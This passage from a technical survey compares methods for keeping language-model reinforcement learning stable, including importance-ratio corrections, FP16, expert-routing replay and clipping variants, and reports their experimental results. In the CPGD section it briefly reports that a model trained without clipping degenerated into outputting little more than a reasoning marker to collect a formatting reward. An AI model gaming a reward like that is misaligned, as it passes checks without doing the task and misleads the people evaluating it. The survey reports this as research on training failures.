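The trainer can compute k for each token or for the whole response. Token-level factors are much less noisy, but they correct only part of the error. Suppose the trainer would begin a solution with method A or method B with equal probability, while the sampler begins with A 60 percent of the time. After that first token, both programs assign the same probabilities. Token-level weighting multiplies the first token of each A response by 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, but gives all later tokens a weight of 1, so the later steps of method A still make up 60 percent of the data. A whole-response factor multiplies every token of each A response by 0.83, which restores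 the correct 50 percent.

Li and Liu (2025) show that, for a response of T tokens, the bias of token-level weighting is at most on the order of T²Δ, where Δ is the largest mismatch at any token. Whole-response weighting has no bias, but the bound on its variance grows exponentially with T. They argue that bias pushes the optimizer toward the wrong solution, while variance stalls it, and they recommend truncating the whole-response factor as a compromise. They consider the token-level bias tolerable when the policies differ only because of recent updates, a difference that clipping can control, but not when software differences or changes in which experts are selected add to the gap.

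Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested these corrections in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, using problems that a sound algorithm should master. They kept 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20 and 80 percent of the time, and made four updates per batch. In BF16, plain GRPO peaked at 73 percent training accuracy in one software framework and 84 percent in another, then collapsed. Token-level truncation raised the peaks to 82 and 88 percent, but training still collapsed. The only change to GRPO's weights that prevented collapse was masking whole responses, which Liu, Li and colleagues had proposed after their own training runs crashed. With masking, learning was slow and accuracy reached at most 95 percent.

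### GSPO's length-normalized ratio

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) also uses one ratio per response, but it takes the nth root for a response of n tokens:

ρ = (probability under the current weights / probability under the old weights)^(1/n)

ESPO uses the same normalization for diffusion models. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets GSPO's clipping range to 0.9997–1.0004. Even within this narrow range, a response of 10,000 tokens can become about 55 times as likely or fall to a twentieth of its old probability. The root also dilutes extreme tokens, so a single token with a ratio of 40 raises the normalized ratio of such a response by only 0.04 percent.

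Both probabilities in GSPO's ratio come from the trainer, so the ratio measures staleness but not the mismatch. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1, so it corrects nothing. GSPO still outlasted token-level truncation in the four-update test, although Qi and colleagues count it among the methods that eventually collapse. In one framework, its gradient norm became an invalid number after 1,200 steps. With eight updates per batch, Ma and colleagues saw GRPO crash at step 120, while GSPO lasted all 180 steps of the experiment. GSPO probably helps by preventing damaging updates that would widen the mismatch, which would also explain why the GSPO run described earlier showed no abnormal growth.

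### IcePop's band and KPop's replacement for it

IcePop, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced for mixture-of-experts models, drops tokens on both sides of a band:

weight = k if α ≤ k ≤ β, otherwise 0

The lower limit matters for tokens that have a high probability under the sampler but a low one under the trainer. Truncation would keep the token in the LongCat example with a weight of about 0.025, while IcePop would remove it.

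Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) later found that IcePop dropped fewer tokens as training went on, even though the mismatch kept widening. A fixed band can miss such gradual growth. If typical errors grew from 1 to 10 percent per token, nearly every ratio would still be well inside a band from 0.4 to 5. When Guo, Sun and colleagues narrowed the band to that range, the mismatch still grew dramatically.

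The band also judges likely and unlikely tokens by the same ratio. KPop, their replacement, reduces each prediction to two outcomes, the sampled token or anything else, and measures the KL divergence between the programs on those two outcomes. The table shows how the two tests can disagree, with the divergence taken from the trainer's probabilities to the sampler's. (KPop's own test is symmetric.)

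| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | k | Band from 0.4 to 5 | Two-outcome KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.33 | drops the token | 0.009 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.56 | keeps the token | 0.51 |

The second disagreement is far more serious, but only the first leaves the band.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the same weakness with an exact identity. If p is the trainer's probability for a token, and d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for it, then

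k = p + (1 − p) · exp(d)

When the disagreement d is 1, the ratio k is 2.5 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. In a mixture-of-experts model, the spread of d changed by less than a factor of two while 1 − p varied by six orders of magnitude. A large ratio therefore often means that the token was unlikely, not that the programs disagreed unusually badly.

Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), limits exp(d) instead of k. This amounts to a cap that depends on the token:

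weight = min( k, 1 + λ(1 − p) )

With their default λ of 2.3, the cap is 3.07 at p = 0.1 and 1.02 at p = 0.99. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three random seeds per method and tested them on five sets of math problems. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
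| Exact token factor | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token-level truncation | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Whole-response masking | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |
| GSPO | 28.90 | 36.47 | 69.23 |
| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| KPop | 33.50 | 36.22 | 69.06 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

CIS has the highest accuracy on all three models, but IcePop trails it by less than a point on each, and KPop beats IcePop only on the largest. Accuracy scores are weak evidence about how long each method would postpone a collapse.

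In the ablations, a fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about as many tokens as CIS, but average accuracy on the smallest model fell to 8.88 percent. Keeping the CIS cap but raising the smallest weights reduced accuracy to 6.01 percent. These results suggest that a badly placed limit can harm accuracy far more than the mismatch it is meant to correct.

### Ring-Zero's change of numerator

The longest test of IcePop comes from Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, who trained models with 104 billion and one trillion parameters without any worked solutions to imitate. Their baseline used the sampler's software for both halves of the importance ratio. They replaced the numerator with the trainer's probability:

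ρ = (current weights in the trainer) / (old weights in the sampler)

This is the full ratio, which includes both mismatch and staleness. The method caps it at 5 and sets no lower limit.

On the 104-billion-parameter model, the baseline collapsed within about 800 steps, and adding IcePop delayed the collapse to about step 2,700. With the new numerator, training stayed stable and the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities remained near zero.

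The new numerator did not achieve this alone. In a separate test, removing the KL penalty made the gap grow without limit until the reward crashed. The recipe also computes the attention softmax and the model's output layer in 32-bit precision, which reduces the mismatch at its source. Even with these measures, Tang and colleagues report that very long responses from the first stage of training widened the gap and led to collapse. Before continuing, they fine-tuned the original model on shortened versions of correct answers from the model produced by that first stage, which made the gap much smaller again.

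The bypass run in the VeXact comparison also used the full ratio, but its reward fell to about 0.4. One difference is that *Ring-Zero* caps the ratio for both positive and negative advantages, as StableDRL does, while ordinary GRPO leaves it uncapped for tokens with negative advantage. This may not explain the bypass run's failure, because its loss had no large spike.

### Subtracting the sampler's average push

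A correction can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose the trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 0.5 each, the sampler gives them 0.6 and 0.4, and both lead to equally good answers, so training should not favor either. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to A's score is +0.5 when the sampler picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. The average is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.1, so training favors A only because the sampler picks it more often.

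*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes subtracting this average, 0.1 in the example, at every position. If the two programs agree, the average is zero and the correction does nothing. Without the correction, the trainer moves toward the sampler's probabilities wherever the expected advantage is positive and away from them wherever it is negative. This does not by itself explain why the mismatch would compound. The sampler receives the new weights after each update, so moving away from the old sampler need not increase the disagreement between the two programs at the new weights.

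In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) tested centering with an 8-bit sampler and a 16-bit trainer. After 40 steps, a 0.6-billion-parameter model solved 26.4 percent of test puzzles with no correction, 43.2 percent with token-level truncation, and 46.5 percent with centering, the same as with a 16-bit sampler.

The numerical part of the mismatch stayed at about 0.02 per token in log-probability throughout these runs. The mismatch grew in other experiments, including those of Qi and colleagues, who saw it rise before every collapse. It could well be constant early in training and grow later, which would explain the difference. Li and colleagues deliberately kept their runs short enough to avoid collapse, whereas the growth that Zhang and colleagues measured began at around step 300.

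### FP16 in place of BF16

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to BF16 and propose running both programs in FP16 instead. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision and three fewer for range. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, so rounding errors are about eight times smaller in FP16.

Because FP16 has a narrower range, it rounds a gradient of 10⁻⁸ to zero. Loss scaling, a standard feature of training software, avoids this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients and then dividing the gradients by the same number. With a factor of 10,000, the software stores this gradient as 10⁻⁴ before dividing it back to 10⁻⁸.

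Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. It did not make the model noticeably better at mathematics before training, so the later gains probably came from the smaller mismatch. In FP16, a simple policy gradient with the unmodified whole-response ratio reached 99 percent accuracy on the 1,460 problems, and the differences between algorithms almost disappeared.

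In further runs under more realistic conditions, BF16 training collapsed after about 600 steps with LoRA and became unstable after about 150 steps on a three-billion-parameter model from another family, while the FP16 runs continued smoothly. Training in BF16 and sampling in 32-bit precision was also stable, but sampling took nearly three times as long.

Other groups found much less benefit. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, FP16 did not prevent the collapse. Yu and colleagues measured gains of only 0.03 to 0.27 points over no correction on their three models. Smaller rounding errors reduce the mismatch, but they can't stop the weights or expert routing from amplifying what remains.

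### Why expert routing magnifies small errors

In an ordinary layer, a small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small change can also alter which experts are used. The router scores every expert, selects the few with the highest scores, and combines their outputs using weights computed from the scores.

Suppose a layer uses the two highest-scoring of three experts. The trainer scores them 2.000, 1.001 and 1.000, so it uses the first and second. In the sampler, rounding swaps the last two scores, so it uses the first and third. The second expert had 27 percent of the weight in the trainer, and in the sampler that weight goes to the third expert, which has different parameters. An error of 0.001 therefore replaces about a quarter of the layer's output, and every later layer receives the changed result.

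These flips are common. Ma and colleagues ran the same 20 million response tokens through both programs with Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 10 percent of routers selected different experts, and 94 percent of tokens were routed differently in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for a dense model with eight billion parameters. Even two passes through the same training software gave a divergence of 0.0008.

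Yu and colleagues found that the programs disagreed more where more layers had chosen different experts. Even where every layer chose the same experts, the spread of the disagreements was about three times that of a dense model. Routing at the current token is therefore a major amplifier of the error, but not its only source. Different choices at earlier tokens may explain some of the rest, because their effects carry forward through the model's internal state.

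### Replaying the sampler's choices

Rollout Routing Replay, a method from Ma and colleagues, records which experts the sampler chose for each token and forces the trainer to use the same ones. The trainer still computes the experts' weights from its own scores, so the router continues to learn. In the three-expert example, the trainer would switch to the first and third experts, with weights of 73 and 27 percent.

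Replay halved the divergence to 0.00075, close to the dense model's value. The table shows when training crashed in runs of up to 180 steps. The fine-tuned model had learned from example answers before reinforcement learning.

| Starting model and updates per batch | GRPO | With token-level truncation | With replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, eight | step 120 | not tested | no crash |
| Fine-tuned, one | step 60 | step 105 | no crash |
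| Base, one | step 105 | no crash | no crash |

In the GRPO run that crashed at step 60, the two programs eventually differed by more than a factor of two on over 10 percent of tokens. With replay, the share was below 1 in 10,000 for most of training. Adding truncation to replay gave no clear benefit. The replay results are encouraging, but 180 steps is short compared with the 2,700 that IcePop lasted in *Ring-Zero*.

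### Which combination is enough?

In December 2025, the Qwen team ran a much larger comparison, using hundreds of thousands of GPU hours (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*). They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with 8-bit sampling and 16-bit training to make the mismatch large.

Their starting point is an approximation. If each token's ratio is 1 + δ, the ratio for the whole response is the product of these terms, and when the δs are small,

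product of (1 + δ) ≈ 1 + sum of the δs

Under this approximation, a token-level objective has the same gradient as the whole-response objective that training is meant to improve. For 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. With δ = 0.001, the product is 2.72 and the approximation gives only 2. The approximation is accurate only when both the mismatch and the staleness are small.

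They tested two kinds of replay. One copies the sampler's expert choices, as above. The other copies the choices the trainer made with the old weights, so it limits changes caused by updates but does not correct the mismatch. Except where noted, every run in the table used a token-level weight that included the mismatch factor, truncated at 5.

| Updates per batch | What kept training stable | What failed |
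|---|---|---|
| One | the token-level weight alone | removing the mismatch factor, even with sampler replay |
| Two | clipping and replay; trainer replay did better | leaving out either clipping or replay |
| Four or eight | clipping and sampler replay | trainer replay, which eventually became unstable |

With one update, sampler replay reduced the mismatch but did not improve the results. Zheng and colleagues suspect that forcing expert choices does some harm, because the trainer then optimizes a slightly different model from the one that would choose its own experts. With more updates, the benefit of keeping the choices fixed outweighs that harm.

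This contradicts the one-update results of Ma and colleagues, where replay prevented crashes without weight correction. To explain the difference, the Qwen team points to the short runs and 16-bit sampling in those experiments. Replay removes errors caused by selecting different experts, but 8-bit sampling also makes each expert's output less accurate, and the token-level weight is still needed to correct for that. Every run with reuse included this weight, so the study does not show whether replay and clipping would be enough without it.

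### Making the two programs identical

Making sampling and training bitwise identical removes the numerical mismatch. Every intermediate number is then the same, so the expert choices are too, and k is exactly 1. Like VeXact, any such system needs a fixed order of additions, which makes it slower. *QaRL* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the loss of flexible scheduling, which gives graphics processors much of their speed.

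*Detent* (2026) lists four systems that achieve an exact match, including VeXact. Sampling programs normally choose among several routines for the same calculation depending on what else is in the batch. *Detent* makes that choice independent of the batch and aims to keep sampling at nearly normal speed. This makes the sampler's results consistent across batches, but the trainer must still use matching arithmetic for k to equal 1.

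### Which policy should training improve?

Even when weight corrections keep training stable, some of the improvement may not carry over to the sampler's version of the policy, which generates the answers in tests and in use. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. They see evidence of it in the masked BF16 run, which peaked at 34 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 39 percent in FP16. Slow learning could also have contributed.

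Liang and colleagues argue that training should improve the sampler's policy. In practice, this means loading a candidate update into the sampler and keeping it only if the sampler's estimated performance improves. The gradient error from the mismatch then matters less, because the test rejects updates that help only the trainer. However, the test requires extra computation and is only as reliable as the estimate.

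Of these corrections, only bitwise-identical software removes the mismatch completely, and the VeXact runs are the best evidence that removing it can prevent a collapse. FP16 and expert replay reduce the mismatch. The strongest results for FP16 come from small dense models, and those for replay come from short runs. Token-level truncation and IcePop have postponed collapses in some runs without preventing them. Runs with whole-response masking, *Ring-Zero*'s ratio and the Qwen team's combinations did not collapse for as long as their developers continued them, but these methods leave some mismatch in place, and the last two depend on other safeguards. The same is true of the learning-rate scheduler, which limits the growth of the mismatch without correcting either program.

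## Reused and outdated samples in PPO-style training

The importance ratio of an autoregressive model can also move far from 1 because the policy has really changed since it produced the rollouts. This happens when the trainer takes many inner updates on one batch, or when the sampler runs in parallel with the trainer, using old weights. Staleness is the number of updates by which the rollouts lag behind the current policy. These ratios need no estimation, so a ratio of 50 means the token or response has become 50 times as likely.

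Real drift and estimation noise produce different distributions of ratios. Exact ratios average 1 over rollouts that the current policy has not yet trained on, so many small ratios must balance a few large ones. The table compares the two cases, assuming the log-ratio is normally distributed.

| Source of the spread | Standard deviation of the log-ratio | Median ratio | Ratios above 100 | Ratios below 0.01 |
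|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation noise | 2 | 1 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Policy drift | 2 | 0.14 | 0.05% | 9.6% |
| Estimation noise | 3 | 1 | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Policy drift | 3 | 0.011 | 0.12% | 49% |

For a given standard deviation, noise and drift reduce the effective sample size equally, but drift produces far fewer very large ratios than noise and far more very small ones.

### Dual clipping

Researchers at Tencent encountered PPO's missing cap in 2019, while training a program to play the battle game *Honor of Kings*. Each update used about 197,000 samples from many older versions of the policy. On average, at most 1 in 1,000 exact ratios can be 1,000 or higher, but that still allows nearly 200 in a batch of this size.

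Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a ratio gives the update unbounded variance when the advantage is negative. Their repair, dual clipping, adds a second limit for negative advantages:

max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), cA )

They set ε to 0.2 and c to 3. With an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 2, the objective is −2, as in ordinary PPO. If the ratio is 1,000 instead, ordinary PPO gives −1,000, but dual clipping replaces this with the constant −3, so the sample no longer affects the update. StableDRL would instead keep such a rollout with a weight of 6.

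Dual clipping prevents a large ratio from causing a gradient spike. But it also removes the correction for a bad action that has actually become four times as likely, a case PPO's designers deliberately left uncapped.

The finished program won 2,096 of 2,100 public matches, but this is little evidence for dual clipping because Ye and colleagues' ablations tested other parts of the system, such as its memory and its rules for excluding impossible moves. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the same dual-clip objective to avoid instability in a later game-playing system.

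### Clipping with degraded representations

PPO's clipping has another gap, whatever the sign of the advantage. Clipping stops a sample from pushing its own probability further, but other samples can still push it. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele et al., 2024) shows how this can make clipping fail when a network's internal representations deteriorate.

They use an example with two situations, x and y, and two possible actions. The network has deteriorated so far that it represents each situation by a single number. Suppose the number for x is twice the number for y, both actions start at a probability of 0.5, and the first action was good in both situations. Clipping the probability ratio at 1.2 should stop the first action's probability at 0.6 in each situation. But when it reaches 0.6 in x, it is only about 0.55 in y, so training on the samples from y continues to raise it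 in both. By the time it reaches 0.6 in y, it has reached 0.69 in x, which is 1.38 times its starting value. If the two numbers have opposite signs, training on the samples from either situation lowers the first action's probability in the other.

In a healthy network, updates for different situations interfere less with each other. Moalla and colleagues measured the health of the representation by its rank, the number of directions needed to capture 99 percent of the variation in the last hidden layer. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated robots, with two kinds of network for each robot and five random seeds per setting. Rank declined in five games and in seven of the eight robot settings. Performance collapsed in three games and on three robots.

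More passes over each batch made the collapse happen sooner, but it happened at every setting once training ran long enough. Around the collapse, the probability ratios below PPO's lower limit became extremely small. The paper describes a feedback loop in which poor representations weaken the clipping, and the larger policy changes then damage the representations further. In the end, the network gave the same nearly uniform probabilities in every state and had lost much of its ability to learn anything new.

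New rollouts reset the importance ratio, but they do not repair the network's representations. Damaged representations could therefore carry a feedback loop between updates and policy drift from one batch to the next.

The best evidence for a causal role comes from adding a penalty on changes in the hidden layer's inputs during each round of updates. The penalty kept ratios closer to the clipping range and prevented performance from collapsing in two games where it previously had. Resetting Adam's running averages after every batch also improved the representations and reduced how far the ratios went outside the clipping range, but it did not prevent collapse, so momentum left over from earlier batches was not the whole cause, at least in these games.

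The networks were small and lacked the normalization layers that language models use throughout, so rank could behave quite differently in a language model. Tracking rank before a reward collapse would be a useful test.

### Taking the ratio out of the loss

In *CPGD*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of limiting the ratio in a language model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 15,616 mathematics problems that combine text and images. None of the runs had a KL penalty toward a fixed reference model.

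| Training objective | Result |
|---|---|
| GRPO without clipping | collapse |
| GRPO | collapse |
| GRPO with dual clipping at 3 | stable |
| GRPO with a penalty on policy drift | stable |
| Policy gradient without a ratio or clipping | no collapse of the ratios, but responses became trivial |
| Policy gradient without a ratio in the loss, with clipping | stable |

GRPO and GRPO with dual clipping differ only in how they treat high ratios with negative advantage, so comparing them suggests that the lack of a cap in plain GRPO can cause a collapse even when ratios are exact. The plotted curves show only accuracy, response length and the share of clipped ratios, so they do not establish that the missing cap led to the collapse through a gradient spike.

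The number of inner updates per sampled batch is also unclear. Liu and colleagues list a batch size of 128 for both sampling and training, with eight responses per prompt. If both batch sizes counted prompts, there would be one update per sampled batch and clipping would have no effect. But clipping affected about 1 percent of ratios, so the training batch size probably counted responses, which gives eight updates.

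The drift penalty pulls the probabilities of drifted samples back, whereas dual clipping discards samples that have drifted too far. For each token, the penalty adds a push proportional to ρ − 1 in the opposite direction to the drift. A token with ρ = 1.5 gets a downward push of 0.5 times the penalty's coefficient, and one with ρ = 0.6 gets an upward push of 0.4 times the coefficient.

Liu and colleagues propose CPGD, which combines this penalty with clipping and removes the ratio from the main part of the loss. They removed the ratio because they argue that it amplifies policy shift. PPO's gradient equals the ordinary policy gradient multiplied by ρ, so for a good response with a ratio of 1.2, one PPO step is 20 percent longer and moves the ratio further past the limit.

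They state this as a proposition for any ratio at either edge of the clipping range, which is too general. For a bad response at the lower edge, ρ is 0.8, so PPO's step is 20 percent shorter and moves the ratio less. For a bad response at the upper edge, both methods move the ratio back toward 1. The ratio can still make this correction far too large, as in a gradient spike, but the proposition does not cover this case.

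Clipping was still necessary after the ratio was removed. Without clipping, the model learned to produce little more than the marker that opens its reasoning, which earned a reward for correct formatting. Someone who tested only on problems like those in training could easily have missed the failure, because accuracy there was 65.9 percent, compared with 66.2 percent with clipping. On a set of olympiad problems, the model scored 8.0 percent without clipping and 20.8 percent with it.

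### Rollouts from ten updates ago

Asynchronous training lets the sampler and trainer work at the same time, so the trainer doesn't have to wait for the longest responses in every batch. However, the sampler always uses somewhat old weights.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with rollouts up to ten updates old. They weighted each response by its whole-response ratio, truncated at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed. The KL divergence between the sampler's and trainer's policies rose sharply at that point, and the reward fell. In a separate tool-use run with rollouts at most two updates old, the gradient norm spiked briefly just before the collapse.

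These runs come close to showing the whole loop, from uneven weights through a spike to policy drift. But the order of the first two signals, effective sample size and KL divergence, is weak evidence of causation, because both measure the gap between the same two policies. If the log-ratio is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL divergence is s²/2. At s = 2, the effective sample size has already fallen to 1.8 percent of the batch, while the KL divergence is only 2 and can keep rising without limit. A steadily growing gap would therefore look like a collapse in effective sample size followed by a surge in KL divergence.

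Huang and colleagues compute the effective sample size from raw ratios, but the update uses truncated weights, so a low value does not by itself show that a few responses dominated the update. Suppose one response in a batch of 512 has a ratio of 1,000 and the rest have a ratio of 1. The effective sample size is 2.3 with the raw ratios but 468 after truncation at 8. A few responses can dominate the truncated weights only if most of the others have ratios far below 1. For example, with 12 responses at 8 and 500 at 0.01, the effective sample size is 13.

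Their method, variance-controlled policy optimization (VCPO), provides better evidence because it intervenes. It makes two changes:

learning rate = usual rate × √(effective sample size ratio / its value with fresh rollouts)

baseline = Σ w²‖g‖²R / Σ w²‖g‖²

The effective sample size ratio is the effective sample size divided by the batch size. If it falls from 1 to 0.04, the rule cuts the learning rate to a fifth of its usual value. This shortens AdamW's step directly, whereas AdamW largely undoes a uniform reduction in gradient size. A badly weighted batch therefore causes less policy drift.

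In the baseline, w is a response's weight, g is the gradient of its log-probability, and R is its reward. Suppose four of eight responses are right, all gradients are equally long, and every response has a weight of 1 except one wrong response, which has a weight of 8. With the ordinary baseline of 0.5, this outlier contributes 8 × 0.5 = 4 to the update. The new baseline is only 4/71, or 0.056, because an outlier pulls it toward its own reward. This reduces the outlier's contribution to 0.45.

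Each change made training more stable, and the two together worked best. With rollouts up to ten updates old, VCPO reached 71.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 72.0 percent for synchronous training, and used 93 GPU hours instead of 134. It also remained stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old.

Huang and colleagues tried simpler remedies in the same kind of asynchronous training. Truncating or masking the ratios delayed collapse at best, whether the limit was 2 or 8 and whether the ratios were computed for tokens, whole responses or length-normalized responses. Adding a small KL penalty to the reward did not prevent collapse either. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth of its usual value made training more stable, but it slowed learning and lowered final accuracy. Smaller steps therefore explain part of VCPO's success, but VCPO has the advantage of taking them mainly when the weights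 are uneven.

Even with fresh rollouts, the tool-using model's weights were uneven enough to reduce the effective sample size to 55 percent of the batch, presumably because small mismatches added up over responses of up to 12,288 tokens. Huang and colleagues tested truncation and masking on GPUs chosen partly because they make the mismatch larger.

### Shrinking the update when clipping removes a lot

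In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026) use the amount that clipping removes as a warning sign. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. In a failed run, the advantages became highly variable between steps 250 and 300, and the share of valid search requests fell sharply. The gradient norm exploded after this first visible damage to the policy, and may have made the damage much worse.

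Most of the clipped tokens were formatting symbols, such as the angle brackets around a search request. A small change in how the model writes these symbols can make the request invalid, which may explain why the failure was so abrupt.

SO-PPO first replaces each token's ratio with the geometric mean of the ratios in its turn, much as GSPO does for a whole response. This change reduced gradient norms by several orders of magnitude, but spikes of 1,000 to 2,000 remained.

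SO-PPO then rescales the whole update:

new gradient = PPO gradient / max(‖C‖, δ)

C is the sum of the gradient contributions that clipping removed, and δ is normally 1. If C has length 50 and the remaining gradient has length 100, the rule divides the remaining gradient by 50, which reduces its length to 2. If clipping removed almost nothing, the gradient doesn't change. The rule can shrink the gradient of an extreme batch below those of other batches, whereas an ordinary cap on the gradient norm can only bring it down to their length. This limits how far a gradient spike moves the policy.

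The rule can miss a spike caused by a bad token with a high ratio. PPO never clips such a token, so it adds nothing to C, and the batch could have C equal to zero and pass through unchanged. The method relies on C and the gradient norm rising together, as they did in the PPO run that Li and colleagues measured.

SO-GRPO applies the rescaling to GRPO without the turn-level ratio, so it better isolates the effect of the rescaling. In curves averaged over three runs on a set of open-domain questions, GRPO and GSPO became unstable, while SO-GRPO stayed stable and kept the KL divergence near zero. An ordinary norm cap delayed PPO's decline but did not prevent it. SO-PPO stayed stable with or without that cap.

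To test heavier reuse, Li and colleagues split each batch into four parts and made one update with each. Only the first update started from the policy that generated the batch. PPO's success rate eventually fell as its KL divergence and share of clipped tokens rose, while SO-PPO remained stable.

### A collapse with very small ratios

Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, went much further and generated enough rollouts for 1,024 updates at once, to avoid switching between the sampling and training programs hundreds of times. They used each response in only one update, but the data still became badly outdated.

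With GRPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping removed more and more tokens, and accuracy leveled off early. A range of 0 to 5 gave much faster learning, followed by a collapse. Before the collapse, the average probability ratio for tokens in bad responses dropped sharply, while it stayed near 1 in stable runs. With the lower limit at 0, GRPO keeps reducing the probability of tokens that have already become much less likely.

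Tian and colleagues call a token a trigger if it belongs to a bad response and its ratio is below 0.0001. For example, a token that had a probability of 0.5 under the behavior policy meets the ratio condition if its probability is now below 0.00005. They then tested whether the triggers caused the collapse.

Take a bad response of five tokens with ratios of 0.9, 0.00005, 0.8, 0.00002 and 1.1. Tokens 2 and 4 are triggers. The experiment removed different parts of such responses from the update:

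| Tokens removed from a bad response with a trigger | Removed in the example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | collapse |
| Triggers only | 2 and 4 | collapse |
| Tokens after the first trigger, except other triggers | 3 and 5 | stable |
| All tokens after the first trigger | 3, 4 and 5 | stable |
| The whole response | 1 to 5 | stable |

Removing the triggers did not help, because GRPO multiplies each token's gradient by its ratio, which already gives them almost no weight. Removing tokens 3 and 5 was enough, although their ratios are ordinary. The damage therefore seems to come from tokens like these that follow a trigger.

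The tokens after an unlikely token get the wrong weights because the current policy would almost never reach them. The correct weight for token 3 is its own ratio multiplied by the ratios of the tokens before it, or 0.9 × 0.00005 × 0.8 = 0.000036. GRPO uses only the token's own ratio, 0.8, which is about 22,000 times too large. Training therefore keeps changing how the model continues a text it has practically stopped writing, and those changes also affect other texts because the model uses the same parameters for all of them.

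Tian and colleagues support this explanation with a theorem about how much the prefixes in the data differ from those the current policy would write. If the affected tokens make up a share m of the data and their prefixes are now, on average, r times as likely as before, the chi-square divergence, which measures this difference, is at least m(1 − r)²/r. With m = 1 percent and r = 0.0001, that is about 100. The bound shows that the data can mismatch the policy badly even when the tokens' own ratios look normal, but it does not prove that this mismatch makes the reward fall.

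The masking experiment is stronger evidence, though the masks also remove different numbers of tokens. In a later comparison, masking only the non-trigger tokens after the first trigger removed 11.7 percent of all tokens in the first quarter of training. Triggers alone are probably a much smaller share. Masking an equal number of random tokens in bad responses would help test whether any large reduction in negative updates prevents collapse.

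Their method, μ-GRPO, removes the whole response if it contains a trigger. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 48.0 percent accuracy, compared with 41.8 percent for GRPO with the same outdated data and 47.3 percent for GRPO with rollouts generated for four updates at a time. Training with μ-GRPO took 18.1 hours, compared with 23.7 for the four-update version. The accuracies are from each run's best checkpoint, so the evidence for stability comes from the training curves rather than these scores.

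Large ratios still mattered, since removing the upper limit of 5 on them reduced accuracy from 48.0 to 43.6 percent. But in GRPO's formula that limit affects only good responses, so the experiment did not test the effect of having no cap for bad ones.

Tian and colleagues' rule removed no tokens when they used only four updates per batch, so triggers are unlikely to explain collapses in ordinary GRPO training with fairly fresh rollouts.

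This experiment breaks the link between policy drift and later harmful updates. Drift can lead to those updates without a huge ratio. In Zhong and colleagues' account of diffusion models, noise gives a bad response too much weight by making its ratio too large. In the μ-GRPO experiment, the trainer gives later tokens too much weight by ignoring a tiny ratio earlier in the response. Capping large ratios would not change those weights.

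Length normalization could cause a similar error in diffusion models. If each token in a 256-token response becomes about 3.5 percent less likely, the response's raw ratio falls to 0.0001, but ESPO's normalized ratio is still 0.965. If the response has a negative advantage, ESPO keeps lowering its probability with almost full weight. Removing such responses from an ESPO run would directly test whether they contribute to its collapse.

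## Collapses that do not need importance ratios

An importance ratio that is always 1 can't be noisy or give one rollout more weight than another. Training with such a ratio still collapses in both diffusion and autoregressive models, so the loop between ratios, gradient spikes and policy drift can't be the only cause of reward collapse.

### Runs with the ratio fixed at 1

Zhong and colleagues include one of these runs among the collapses that motivate their paper. They trained a diffusion model with an ordinary policy gradient and held the ratio at 1, but the reward still collapsed. The run appears as a single curve in an overview figure, without its task, settings or number of inner updates. The number of updates matters a great deal because with one update per batch, neither noise in the ratio nor drift within a batch could have contributed. If the trainer reused rollouts and left out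 the correction, as SPG did in the stress test, outdated rollouts could have caused the collapse.

The autoregressive evidence is better documented. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, start from the gradient of PPO's objective for one token:

(0 if clipped, otherwise 1) × advantage × ρ × gradient of the log-probability

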